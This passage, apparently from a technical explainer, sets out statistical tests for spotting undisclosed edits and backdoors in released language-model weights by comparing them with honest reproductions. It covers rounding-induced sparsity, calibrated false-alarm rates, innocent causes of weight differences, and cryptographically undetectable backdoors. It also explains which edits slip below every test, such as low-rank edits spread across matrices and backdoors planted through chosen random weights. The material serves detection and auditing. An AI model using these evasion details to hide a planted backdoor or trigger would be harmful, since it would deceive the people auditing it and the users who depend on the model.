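It is therefore safest to base the limit on the largest entries of honest pairs rather than on a formula. Dividing each entry by the typical noise in its own matrix or row first also helps, because pooling matrices with different noise levels produces heavy tails even if each follows a bell curve. Even a limit as high as 130σ would still be useful after repeated post-training. With σ = 0.00008, that limit is about 0.01, and flipping the sign of a weight of 0.02 changes it by 0.04, about four times the limit.

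### Many changes that are each too small to stand out

A developer could also make thousands of smaller changes, none of which reaches the limit. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a test for this situation, based on an idea from the statistician John Tukey. The test checks whether there are more fairly large entries than noise alone would produce, even if no single entry stands out.

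The verifier first gives each entry a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce an entry at least that large in either direction. With the N p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the test statistic is

HC = max over i of √N (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

Here i/N is the share of entries at least as extreme as the i-th one, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share that noise should produce. The formula divides the excess, i/N − p₍ᵢ₎, by its standard deviation and takes the largest result over all cut-offs, usually leaving out the less extreme half of the entries.

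For example, suppose someone moves 3,000 scattered entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by 2.5σ each. The edit's norm is 137σ, or 3.3% of the noise's norm, and it raises the norm of the weight difference by only 0.06%. The largest-entry test, with a limit of 6.2σ for this one matrix, would catch the edit only about three times in ten. Counting the entries beyond 4.5σ would detect it more reliably. Noise alone should produce about 114 such entries, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the edit adds about 68, which is more than six standard deviations.

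To use higher criticism, the verifier doesn't need to know in advance how many entries changed or by how much. Donoho and Jin proved that, for large N, it succeeds wherever the best possible test does, even one that uses both numbers. In theory, the largest-entry test does just as well when there are fewer changes than the fourth root of N, which is 64 for this matrix. Higher criticism is therefore most useful for hundreds or thousands of changes, and adds little for a trojan of ten weights.

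It is also very sensitive to the shape of the noise. If the noise in the example followed a double exponential distribution, about 29,000 honest entries would be beyond 4.5σ. Another 68 would make no visible difference, and a verifier who assumed a normal distribution would reject every honest release.

*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops tests that don't require a known noise distribution. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference* (2014) describes a version of the problem that assumes only that the noise is symmetric around zero. That assumption is reasonable for honest pairs, because swapping two runs of the same recipe reverses the sign of every entry in the weight difference. The verifier can then check whether the extreme entries are mostly positive or mostly negative. This check would miss an edit with equal numbers of increases and decreases.

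### Testing rows and columns for a changed neuron

A neuron in an MLP has one row in the up projection, one row in the gate matrix if there is one, and one column in the down projection. In Llama-3.2-1B each of these has 2,048 entries, which accounts for the 6,144 weights of the one-neuron backdoor. If someone changes a neuron, the changes fall in those rows and that column, so the verifier can look for them by adding up the squared entries in each row and column of the weight difference.

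In ideal noise, the squared norm of a row of 4,096 entries averages 4,096σ², with a standard deviation of about 90σ². A model with 224 square matrices of this width has about 1.8 million rows and columns, so keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% requires a limit about six standard deviations above the average. An edit of norm 23σ in one row is enough to reach that limit. If the edit is spread evenly across the row, it changes each entry by 0.36σ, which is far too small for the largest-entry test to detect.

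### How the entry and rank tests overlap

As in the 3-by-3 example, a change to one entry is a rank-one matrix whose only nonzero singular value is the size of the change. A change to one row is also rank-one. The test on singular values could therefore detect either change, but only if its singular value is above the spectral threshold. That threshold is 64σ for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so the test would miss an entry moved by 10σ.

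The next table compares the tests for one edited 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in a model with 224 such matrices. All limits correspond to an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. The first three assume ideal noise of known σ, and the last assumes that the norm of honest reproduction noise varies by 6%.

| Test | Edit that it suits best | Norm needed | Share of the noise norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | One entry | 7σ | 0.17% |
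| Row or column norm | One row or column | 23σ | 0.6% |
| Largest singular value | Any rank-one matrix | 71σ | 1.7% |
| Matrix norm | Any | 3,070σ | 75% |

A test can find smaller edits when it matches the edit's form more closely. A rank-one edit of strength 71σ that is spread evenly over the whole matrix, as a ROME edit roughly is, changes each entry by 0.017σ. The largest-entry test could detect such an edit only if it were about 400 times as strong. If a rank-one edit is instead spread evenly over a smaller block, the largest-entry test and the rank-one test are equally sensitive when the block has about 100 entries.

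The spectral test also depends on how the changed entries are arranged. A hundred entries moved by 7σ each have a joint norm of 70σ. If they all lie in one row, they form a rank-one matrix of strength 70σ, just above the spectral threshold. If no two share a row or column, they form a matrix of rank 100 whose singular values are all 7σ, too small for the spectral test to detect. The largest-entry test works equally well in both cases.

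### Why honest differences can be sparse

The tests above treat noise as continuous, but stored weights can take only certain values. In bfloat16, as *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) explains, the spacing between neighbouring values near a weight w is

2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7),

where the brackets mean rounding down. Near 0.02 the spacing is 0.00012. As with normalization weights, a smaller honest difference either disappears or appears as a full step.

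With σ = 0.00008, about half of the weights near 0.02 would be identical in the release and the reproduction. The noise estimated for OLMo 2's second post-training stage is smaller, at 0.05% of the weight norm. That gives σ = 0.00001, and about 93% of them would be identical. D can therefore be mostly zeros without any tampering.

Rounding can also cause false alarms in the largest-entry test. The spacing between representable values grows with the weight, and near 0.5 it is 0.0039. If honest noise pushes such a weight across a rounding boundary, the entry in D is 0.0039, or 49 times a σ of 0.00008. A verifier who used one σ for the whole matrix would mistake it for an edit. Measuring each change in units of the local spacing avoids this. The verifier should also round the reproduction to the release's format before subtracting. Otherwise D contains the release's rounding error, which near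 0.02 has a standard deviation of about 0.000035, more than three times the noise from the second stage.

### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good answers, is the best-studied source of sparse weight differences. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The RL changes were spread over nearly all matrices, and their rank was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

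Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable when the spacing between storable values depends on the size of the weight. A weight near 0.000001, for instance, can double and still count as unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues used a much smaller tolerance on one model, the share of unchanged weights fell from 81% to 52%. Zhu and colleagues counted weights as unchanged only if their stored values were identical, and found 36% to 92% unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning.

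Researchers also disagree about the cause. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that most weights remain untouched throughout training, mainly because the model learns from text similar to what it already produces. Several later measurements point to rounding instead:

- *RL's Razor* (2025) repeated the same training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the sparsity was gone.
- Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured a 30-billion-parameter model during RL. In an average step, 99.5% of the weights changed in 32-bit precision, 2.4% in a finer 16-bit format, 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.
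- Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, although about 99% of the bfloat16 weights didn't change.

Miahi and Belilovsky attribute this to the small steps that RL requires. At their learning rate, one step typically moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 that starts exactly on a bfloat16 value must move 0.00006 before its stored value changes, which takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

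Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding hides small changes but argue that it can't fully explain the sparsity. The software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so small changes can accumulate over thousands of steps, yet many weights still end up at their original stored values. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, changed many of the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. So the change is dense, rounding hides its smaller parts, and the starting model strongly influences which parts are small.

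That also explains why sparsity isn't unique to RL. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. In *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning on school mathematics moved only 15% to 31% of the weights in three models by more than 0.000001. Larger updates leave few weights unchanged. According to *D-QRELO* (2026), fine-tuning moves the weights of recent models by 0.002 to 0.004 on average, which is 16 to 33 steps for a weight near 0.02.

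For a verifier, the difference between two trained runs matters more than the change from the base model. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with different seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other. Together the runs changed about 51% of the weights, so at least 49% of the entries in their difference were zero, within the tolerance. The difference between two honest RL runs can therefore be about half zeros, even when the seeds differ.

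The remaining entries follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changes form stripes along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. If differences between honest runs have the same stripes, some rows and columns will be much noisier than others, so a test for changed neurons must compare each row with the same row in honest pairs.

The verifier also can't treat a changed weight as suspicious just because it didn't change in the reproduction. In the two-seed experiment, about 14% of all weights changed in the first run but not in the second. The size of a change is better evidence. After a short training stage, most honest differences should be zero or one step, whereas flipping the sign of a weight of 0.02 moves it by more than 300 steps. Edits of a single step are much harder to find. Suppose two honest runs differ in 7% of the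 entries in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and the standard deviation of that count across honest pairs is 6% of its value. Someone could then change 70,000 more entries by one step each and raise the count by only one standard deviation.

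## Reaching a verdict: false alarms and edits the tests miss

A verifier doesn't know what kind of edit to look for, so it makes sense to run several tests on the same weight difference. The comparison below uses the formulas from earlier sections to calculate what four of them would find in a hypothetical model.

### Four edits of equal size in a 7B model

The model has 32 layers with seven matrices each. To keep the arithmetic simple, all 224 matrices are square with 5,600 rows, which gives 7.02 billion weights. The noise is ideal, so every entry is independent and has the same standard deviation σ. The noise norm is 5,600σ in each matrix and 5,600σ × √224, or about 83,800σ, in the whole model. Each edit has 5% of that total, a norm of about 4,190σ, but arranges it differently:

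- The rank-one edit puts all 4,190σ into one direction of one matrix.
- The rank-16 edit covers every matrix. Each gets 4,190σ/√224 = 280σ, divided equally over 16 directions of 280σ/√16 = 70σ.
- The single-weight edit moves 100 weights, each in a different matrix, by 4,190σ/√100 = 419σ.
- The even edit moves every weight up or down by 0.05σ, with no pattern in the signs.

The limits in the table keep the false-alarm rate of each test at 1% for the whole model. The two norm limits assume that honest norms vary by about 6%, as they did for Srivastava and colleagues. The last column gives the size, as a share of the total noise norm, at which at least one test would detect an edit of that form.

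| Edit | Total norm (limit +15%) | Norm of one matrix (limit +25%) | Largest singular value (limit 150.4σ) | Largest entry (limit 7.1σ) | Smallest size found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one, one matrix | +0.125%, missed | +25%, even odds | 4,190σ, found | 0.75σ added, missed | 0.1% |
| Rank 16, every matrix | +0.125%, missed | +0.125%, missed | 149.7σ, missed | about 0.05σ added, missed | 6% |
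| 100 single weights | +0.125%, missed | +0.3%, missed | 432σ, found | 419σ, found | 0.1% |
| Even spread | +0.125%, missed | +0.125%, missed | 149.9σ, missed | 0.05σ added, missed | 56% |

The total norm rises by the same fraction, √(1 + 0.05²) − 1, in every row, so it can't be used to detect any of the four edits. The rank-one edit raises the norm of its matrix from 5,600σ to √(5,600² + 4,190²)σ, or about 6,990σ. That is almost exactly the limit, so the matrix test would detect the edit about half the time. The spectral test detects it by a very wide margin.

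The verifier narrowly misses the rank-16 edit. A direction needs a strength of about 83σ to pass the spectral limit, and each of the edit's 16 directions has 70σ. The verifier would find an edit of the same norm with 11 equal directions, because each would have 84σ. The verifier could also find the rank-16 edit by averaging k reproductions, which reduces the noise in D to √(1 + 1/k) times that of one run. With three reproductions, that factor falls from 1.41 to 1.15, and the strength needed falls from 83σ to 67σ.

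Two of the seven matrices in each layer write into the running vector, so the verifier could also place these 64 matrices side by side. If the edit writes in the same directions throughout the model, this raises the strength of each direction eightfold, to 560σ. The threshold rises only from 75σ to 212σ.

Two of the misses depend on the exact form of the edit. The table assumes that the rank-one edit changes all entries of its matrix equally. If the entries of the column and row whose product is the edit instead follow a bell curve, the largest change is about 10σ, and the largest-entry test finds the edit too. The spectral test misses the even edit only because its signs have no pattern. If every weight rose by 0.05σ, the change to each matrix would be rank-one, like the edit that added 1 to every entry in the 3-by-3 example. Its strength would be 280σ, and the largest singular value would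 be about 300σ.

Most edits that the tests detect in ideal noise are still detectable in worse noise. Suppose honest differences have strong directions at 2.8 times the edge, as Demir and Doğan's simulations suggested. The spectral limit is then about 420σ. The rank-one edit is still ten times stronger than that, but the single weights at 432σ barely exceed it. The largest-entry test would still detect those weights, because even the heaviest-tailed distribution in the previous section raised that test's limit only to about 130σ.

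Edits with equal norms can differ in plausibility. If the verifier repeated only the post-training and σ is about 0.00008, a change of 419σ moves a weight by 0.034, more than the size of a typical weight. If the verifier repeated pretraining, the same multiple of σ would move it by about 11, several hundred times a typical weight. Nobody would make such a change, so a realistic edit to 100 weights would be much smaller relative to pretraining noise.

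### Setting the alarm

The limits above assume noise with a known distribution. A verifier who doesn't want to assume one can rank the release among honest runs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the formula for n honest cases:

p = (1 + number of honest cases at least as extreme) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator stands for the release itself. If the release is honest, it is one of n + 1 cases, each equally likely to be the most extreme. With n honest pairs, p therefore can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so an alarm at 5% needs at least 19 pairs. Leaving out the 1 would give p = 0 whenever the release was the most extreme, as if no honest run could look like that. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that much public software makes this mistake in a related kind of test, understating p and producing too many false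 alarms.

Seven runs can be paired in 21 ways, but the verifier can't treat the 21 distances as independent, because the pairs share runs. An approach that takes less compute than making 19 separate pairs is to put the release and k reproductions into one group, subtract from each run the average of all the others, and rank the resulting scores. This treats every run the same way, and the lowest possible p is again 1/(k + 1). The next table gives the compute needed for a model with 1 billion parameters, using the times that Chang and colleagues measured (about 745 GPU-hours for a pretraining run and 30 for their faster post-training set-up).

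| Reproductions | Lowest possible p | Noise in D, relative to one run | GPU-hours, pretraining | GPU-hours, post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.15 | 2,200 | 90 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.05 | 6,700 | 270 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.03 | 14,200 | 570 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.005 | 73,800 | 3,000 |

Ranking works only if the release and the reproductions differ by chance alone, but the developer's hardware usually adds a difference of its own. The two pretraining reruns by Chang and colleagues were 1.32 apart, but each was 1.34 from the released model, so the released model was the outlier even though it was honest. With 19 reruns on one cluster, a consistent gap this small could rank an honest release last every time. The verifier should therefore spread the reproductions over several GPU types and software versions.

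Running four tests calls for the same kind of correction as testing 224 matrices, and dividing the 5% by four would require 79 honest runs. The verifier can instead divide each of the four results by its usual value in honest runs and rank the runs by the largest. Then 19 honest runs are enough, as long as the verifier settles the formula before looking at the release.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of honest runs the verifier might have drawn. A particular set of 19 may lie close together and make the limit too strict. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. This matters most when a verifier checks many releases against the same honest runs, because one unlucky set then affects every result. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard method of combining p-values, produces too many false alarms in this situation. With three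 times as many cases to test as honest cases, its false-alarm rate in large samples is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

A verifier with only a few runs has to assume something about the distribution. Chang and colleagues compared each rerun with just three released models by computing

z = |x − mean| / (s √(4/3)),

where x is the rerun's loss or benchmark score, and √(4/3) is the factor √(1 + 1/k) for k = 3. They did not estimate s, the standard deviation, from the three models alone. They pooled it over 25 data recipes with three runs each. A verifier could pool the spread of weight distances in the same way, if it is similar across recipes.

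Even a well-calibrated alarm is often wrong when tampering is rare. If one release in 100 contains an undisclosed edit and the tests always find it, a 5% false-alarm rate still flags about five honest releases for every dishonest one. So after an alarm, the verifier should first look for an innocent explanation.

### Innocent causes of a structured difference

Published descriptions of training leave out a lot. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 entries, covering releases and groups of model variants, on 24 requirements for disclosing pretraining. The open-source, reproducible entries met 14 to 18 requirements, and those with only open weights met 1 to 10. A verifier who follows the published recipe exactly may therefore still not repeat what the developer did.

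Developers rarely train a large model straight through from start to finish. According to *COPUS* (2026), the loss of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM spiked about 20 times. Each time, its developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch of data that had set off the spike. For OPT, another language model, the developers lowered the learning rate before restarting. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter run in which 69% of the spikes in the first phase occurred on branches that the team later discarded. A verifier who doesn't know about these restarts will, from some step onwards, train on different data than the developers did.

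Resuming a run can also change it without anybody noticing. In *No Second Run* (2026), one run resumed with its data divided among a different number of GPU groups, and the data loader no longer kept the original order. *Plumbline* (2026) lists five faults in which a resumed run did not restore everything in its checkpoint, and none of them raised an error. In one, the optimizer's step count was lost, and the loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.

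A change in data order can easily set off an alarm if the verifier's honest pairs all used the same order. In Chang and colleagues' post-training experiments, a new order moved the weights about five times as far as rounding alone.

Developers sometimes leave known faults in place. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers found duplicated samples in their prepared data but kept training on them because removing them was difficult. They also moved the run to another cluster partway through. A verifier who removed the duplicates would be departing from the original recipe.

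Software settings that shouldn't affect the results of training may still do so. Chang and colleagues divided the same training among their GPUs in several ways. With one, called ZeRO-2, the loss was higher than in their reference runs on 44 of the 48 steps they inspected, although the data, batch size and learning code were the same.

Other causes arise after training. A developer may release the average of several checkpoints. Converting a model to another file format renames, splits or reorders its matrices, and *Plumbline* lists ten faults in which conversion altered the checkpoint itself. Software often pads the vocabulary to a convenient size. Padding 50,280 tokens to the next multiple of 128 gives 50,304 rows, and no token uses the last 24. These unused rows can differ completely between two honest models. The table lists what each cause should look like in D and how to check for it.

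| Cause | Expected difference | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped or repeated batch | Noise about as large as from a new data order | Repeat the run with that batch left out or doubled |
| Resumed run | Checkpoints agree up to one step, then separate | Compare the developer's checkpoints in order |
| Library change | Somewhat larger noise in most matrices | Make honest pairs that span both versions |
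| Checkpoint averaging | The release is a weighted sum of checkpoints | Fit that sum and see whether only rounding error remains |
| Format conversion | Whole matrices differ, often with unchanged singular values | Convert the reproduction the same way and compare outputs |
| Padded vocabulary rows | Large changes only in unused rows | Leave those rows out |
| Harmless late patch | A low-rank or sparse change, just like a planted edit | Find out what the change does |

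In most of these checks, the verifier guesses the cause, repeats the training or processing with that cause included, and sees whether D shrinks to a size that honest reproduction noise would produce. Chang and colleagues used this method to confirm that their mismatch with Ai2's OLMo 2 model came from the wrong starting branch. For conversion, they required the converted model to give nearly the same scores as the original code on the same inputs, and the top-ranked token matched at every position.

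An explanation should also predict details the verifier hasn't used yet. If the developer blames a skipped batch, the difference should begin at the step where the batch was skipped. A newer library does not explain a weight difference with a single strong direction in one down projection.

### From an unexplained change to its effect

The shape of the weight difference can't distinguish a harmless late patch from a planted edit. A developer who quietly corrects a wrong fact with ROME leaves the same kind of rank-one matrix as one who plants a false fact. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared modified models with clean references and also found weight anomalies in a harmlessly adapted control model. The forensic procedure it proposes therefore requires more than weight anomalies for its strongest verdict. The same work shows why several tests are useful. In the language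 model Phi-2, a spectral test flagged one of two modified matrices, and a test for unusual rows flagged both.

If the innocent explanations don't account for a structured difference, it proves that the release contains a change the declared recipe doesn't explain, but it doesn't prove malice. To investigate further, the verifier can find out when the change was introduced or what it does.

If the developer kept exact records, the two sides can find where their training runs first differ. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, both sides store fingerprints of their checkpoints in a tree, where each fingerprint summarizes those below it. If the top fingerprints differ, they trace the mismatch down the tree to two neighbouring checkpoints, one that matches and one that doesn't. For the 69,369 steps of the pretraining run above, that takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat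 only the training between those two checkpoints. A trainer who refuses to reveal a fingerprint fails the audit. The method works only if both sides can repeat the training bit for bit, since otherwise every checkpoint after the first would differ.

The auditor can also test a random selection of steps. Xia and colleagues have the developer seal the training records before anyone knows which steps the auditor will repeat. A random check of 10 out of 200 steps has a 5% chance of including the bad step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of including at least one if there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by first checking steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This singled out 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

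Without the developer's help, the verifier can test a low-rank change by subtracting the suspicious direction from the released matrix and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. In the worked case, the recovered direction of the rank-one edit has a cosine above 0.999 with the true one, so removing it would restore the matrix almost exactly. If the model then gives a different answer about one company or stops reacting to one phrase, the verifier knows what the change was for. The verifier should run this test on the release because, after repeated pretraining, the reproduction's neurons have different roles and the same direction would mean nothing there.

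It is harder to know which prompts to try, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Translating the strong directions into words can suggest some. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) aims at a more general tool that could answer any question about how two models' behaviour differs. Its tests so far have mostly covered simple differences that one answer can describe. If the verifier finds no effect, it should still report the change as unexplained, and the developer should have to explain it.

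### Edits below every limit

The even edit in the worked case escaped all four tests until it reached 56% of the noise. According to statistical theory, it escaped because the scale of the noise was unknown. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares a test based on the sum of squares with one based on the largest entry. A single change among 7 billion entries must be around 290σ for the sum of squares to detect it, but only about 7σ for the largest entry to do so. When more than about √(7 billion), or 84,000, entries change by equal amounts, the sum of squares is essentially the best test.

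That result assumes that σ is known. If it were, the even edit would be obvious. It adds 17.6 million σ² to a total of 7.02 billion σ², and in ideal noise this total has a standard deviation of only about 118,000σ², so the edit would put it 148 standard deviations above the average. But without σ, the verifier sees only a norm that is 0.125% too large, and honest norms vary by 6%. Dividing by the median doesn't help, because every matrix grows by the same proportion. The shape of the entry distribution doesn't help either, because the edit lowers its kurtosis by 0.0000125, about a fifth of the random variation in that figure even for 7 billion ideal entries.

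If such an edit truly has no pattern, it can't plant a chosen behaviour. For an input vector of length one, ideal noise moves a matrix's output by about σ along any given direction, while a patternless edit moves it by 0.05σ. Even honest noise has little effect on behaviour when post-training is repeated. When Chang and colleagues repeated Ai2's first stage, their model's refusal rates were within 0.8 percentage points of Ai2's on all seven sets of prompts. The even edit in the table adds only 5% to such noise and is unrelated to any input, so it would be undetectable but also useless.

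A working edit has a pattern because it must respond to particular inputs and push towards particular outputs, but that pattern can be too weak for a general test to detect. For a matching input, each direction of the rank-16 edit moves the output by 70σ, about 70 times as much as the noise does along the same direction, yet the edit produces no outlier. There is also some evidence that small changes are enough, since the training behind Khilar's backdoors changed the weights by only about a quarter of the noise estimated for OLMo 2's first post-training stage. A working edit below every limit in the table is therefore plausible, but no published experiment has added one to honest reproduction noise and run these tests on it.

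But a functioning edit is much easier to find once the verifier has some idea of what input triggers it, as with the list of suspected subjects for factual edits. If the verifier guesses one of the input directions of the rank-16 edit, the same test gives a result 46 standard deviations above the ideal-noise average. A rough guess with a cosine of 0.35 to the true direction would give almost six standard deviations. An unusual trigger that isn't on the verifier's list would remain hidden.

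### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The limits so far come from noise, but cryptography gives another that applies even when the verifier can read the released weights perfectly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model reverses its decision.

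Their strongest result concerns networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. A dishonest trainer follows the procedure correctly on the right data, but draws the random weights from a special distribution. These weights look like ordinary bell-curve numbers but contain a hidden regularity tied to the secret key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden neuron, which reverses the answer.

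Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size, can tell such a network from an honest one, even given all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that much post-quantum cryptography also relies on. A second construction, for networks with a different kind of neuron, relies on another hardness assumption. All the spectral and entry tests in the worked case are efficient algorithms, so none of them could find these backdoors in the network's weights. If the verifier reproduced the model with fresh random numbers, the subtraction wouldn't help either, because the first layer of D would be the difference between two matrices that both look random.

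Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the result to deeper networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks can have many trained layers after a fixed random first layer that compresses its input. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, and finding such pairs of inputs without the key is still a hard cryptographic problem. The honest and backdoored weights have nearly the same probability distribution, so the backdoor is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the best possible test gains an advantage of only about √(m/n), up to smaller factors. The researchers also point out that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find even better ways to fool the model.

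In both results the trainer tampers only with the randomness. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, demand proof that they were drawn correctly, or have several parties generate them together. For a published model, the simplest option is to require a fixed public seed, the short number from which a standard generator produces all the others. The trainer then can't choose what the generator produces. Publishing the random numbers themselves is not enough, since the backdoored ones look just as random, and the proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds when the trainer reveals them.

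A reproduction from that seed exposes the backdoor, which no test could find in the release alone. The first layer is never trained, so an honest release and its reproduction have the same first layer, and that part of D is zero. A specially drawn layer would be unrelated to the reproduced one, and the norm of their difference would be about 1.41 times the layer's own norm. Even the simplest norm test would detect this. Chang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they checked a language model's starting weights against its seed.

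This answer requires the client to specify the training procedure completely, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that the problem is considerably harder when the trainer also provides the expertise. It also works best on layers that training doesn't change. Training a language model changes all its main matrices, and after a full pretraining run the noise in D is larger than the weights, so a verifier has to check the starting weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive that much training. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an extension that covers some language models, based on a method for scrambling programs, but it is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs.
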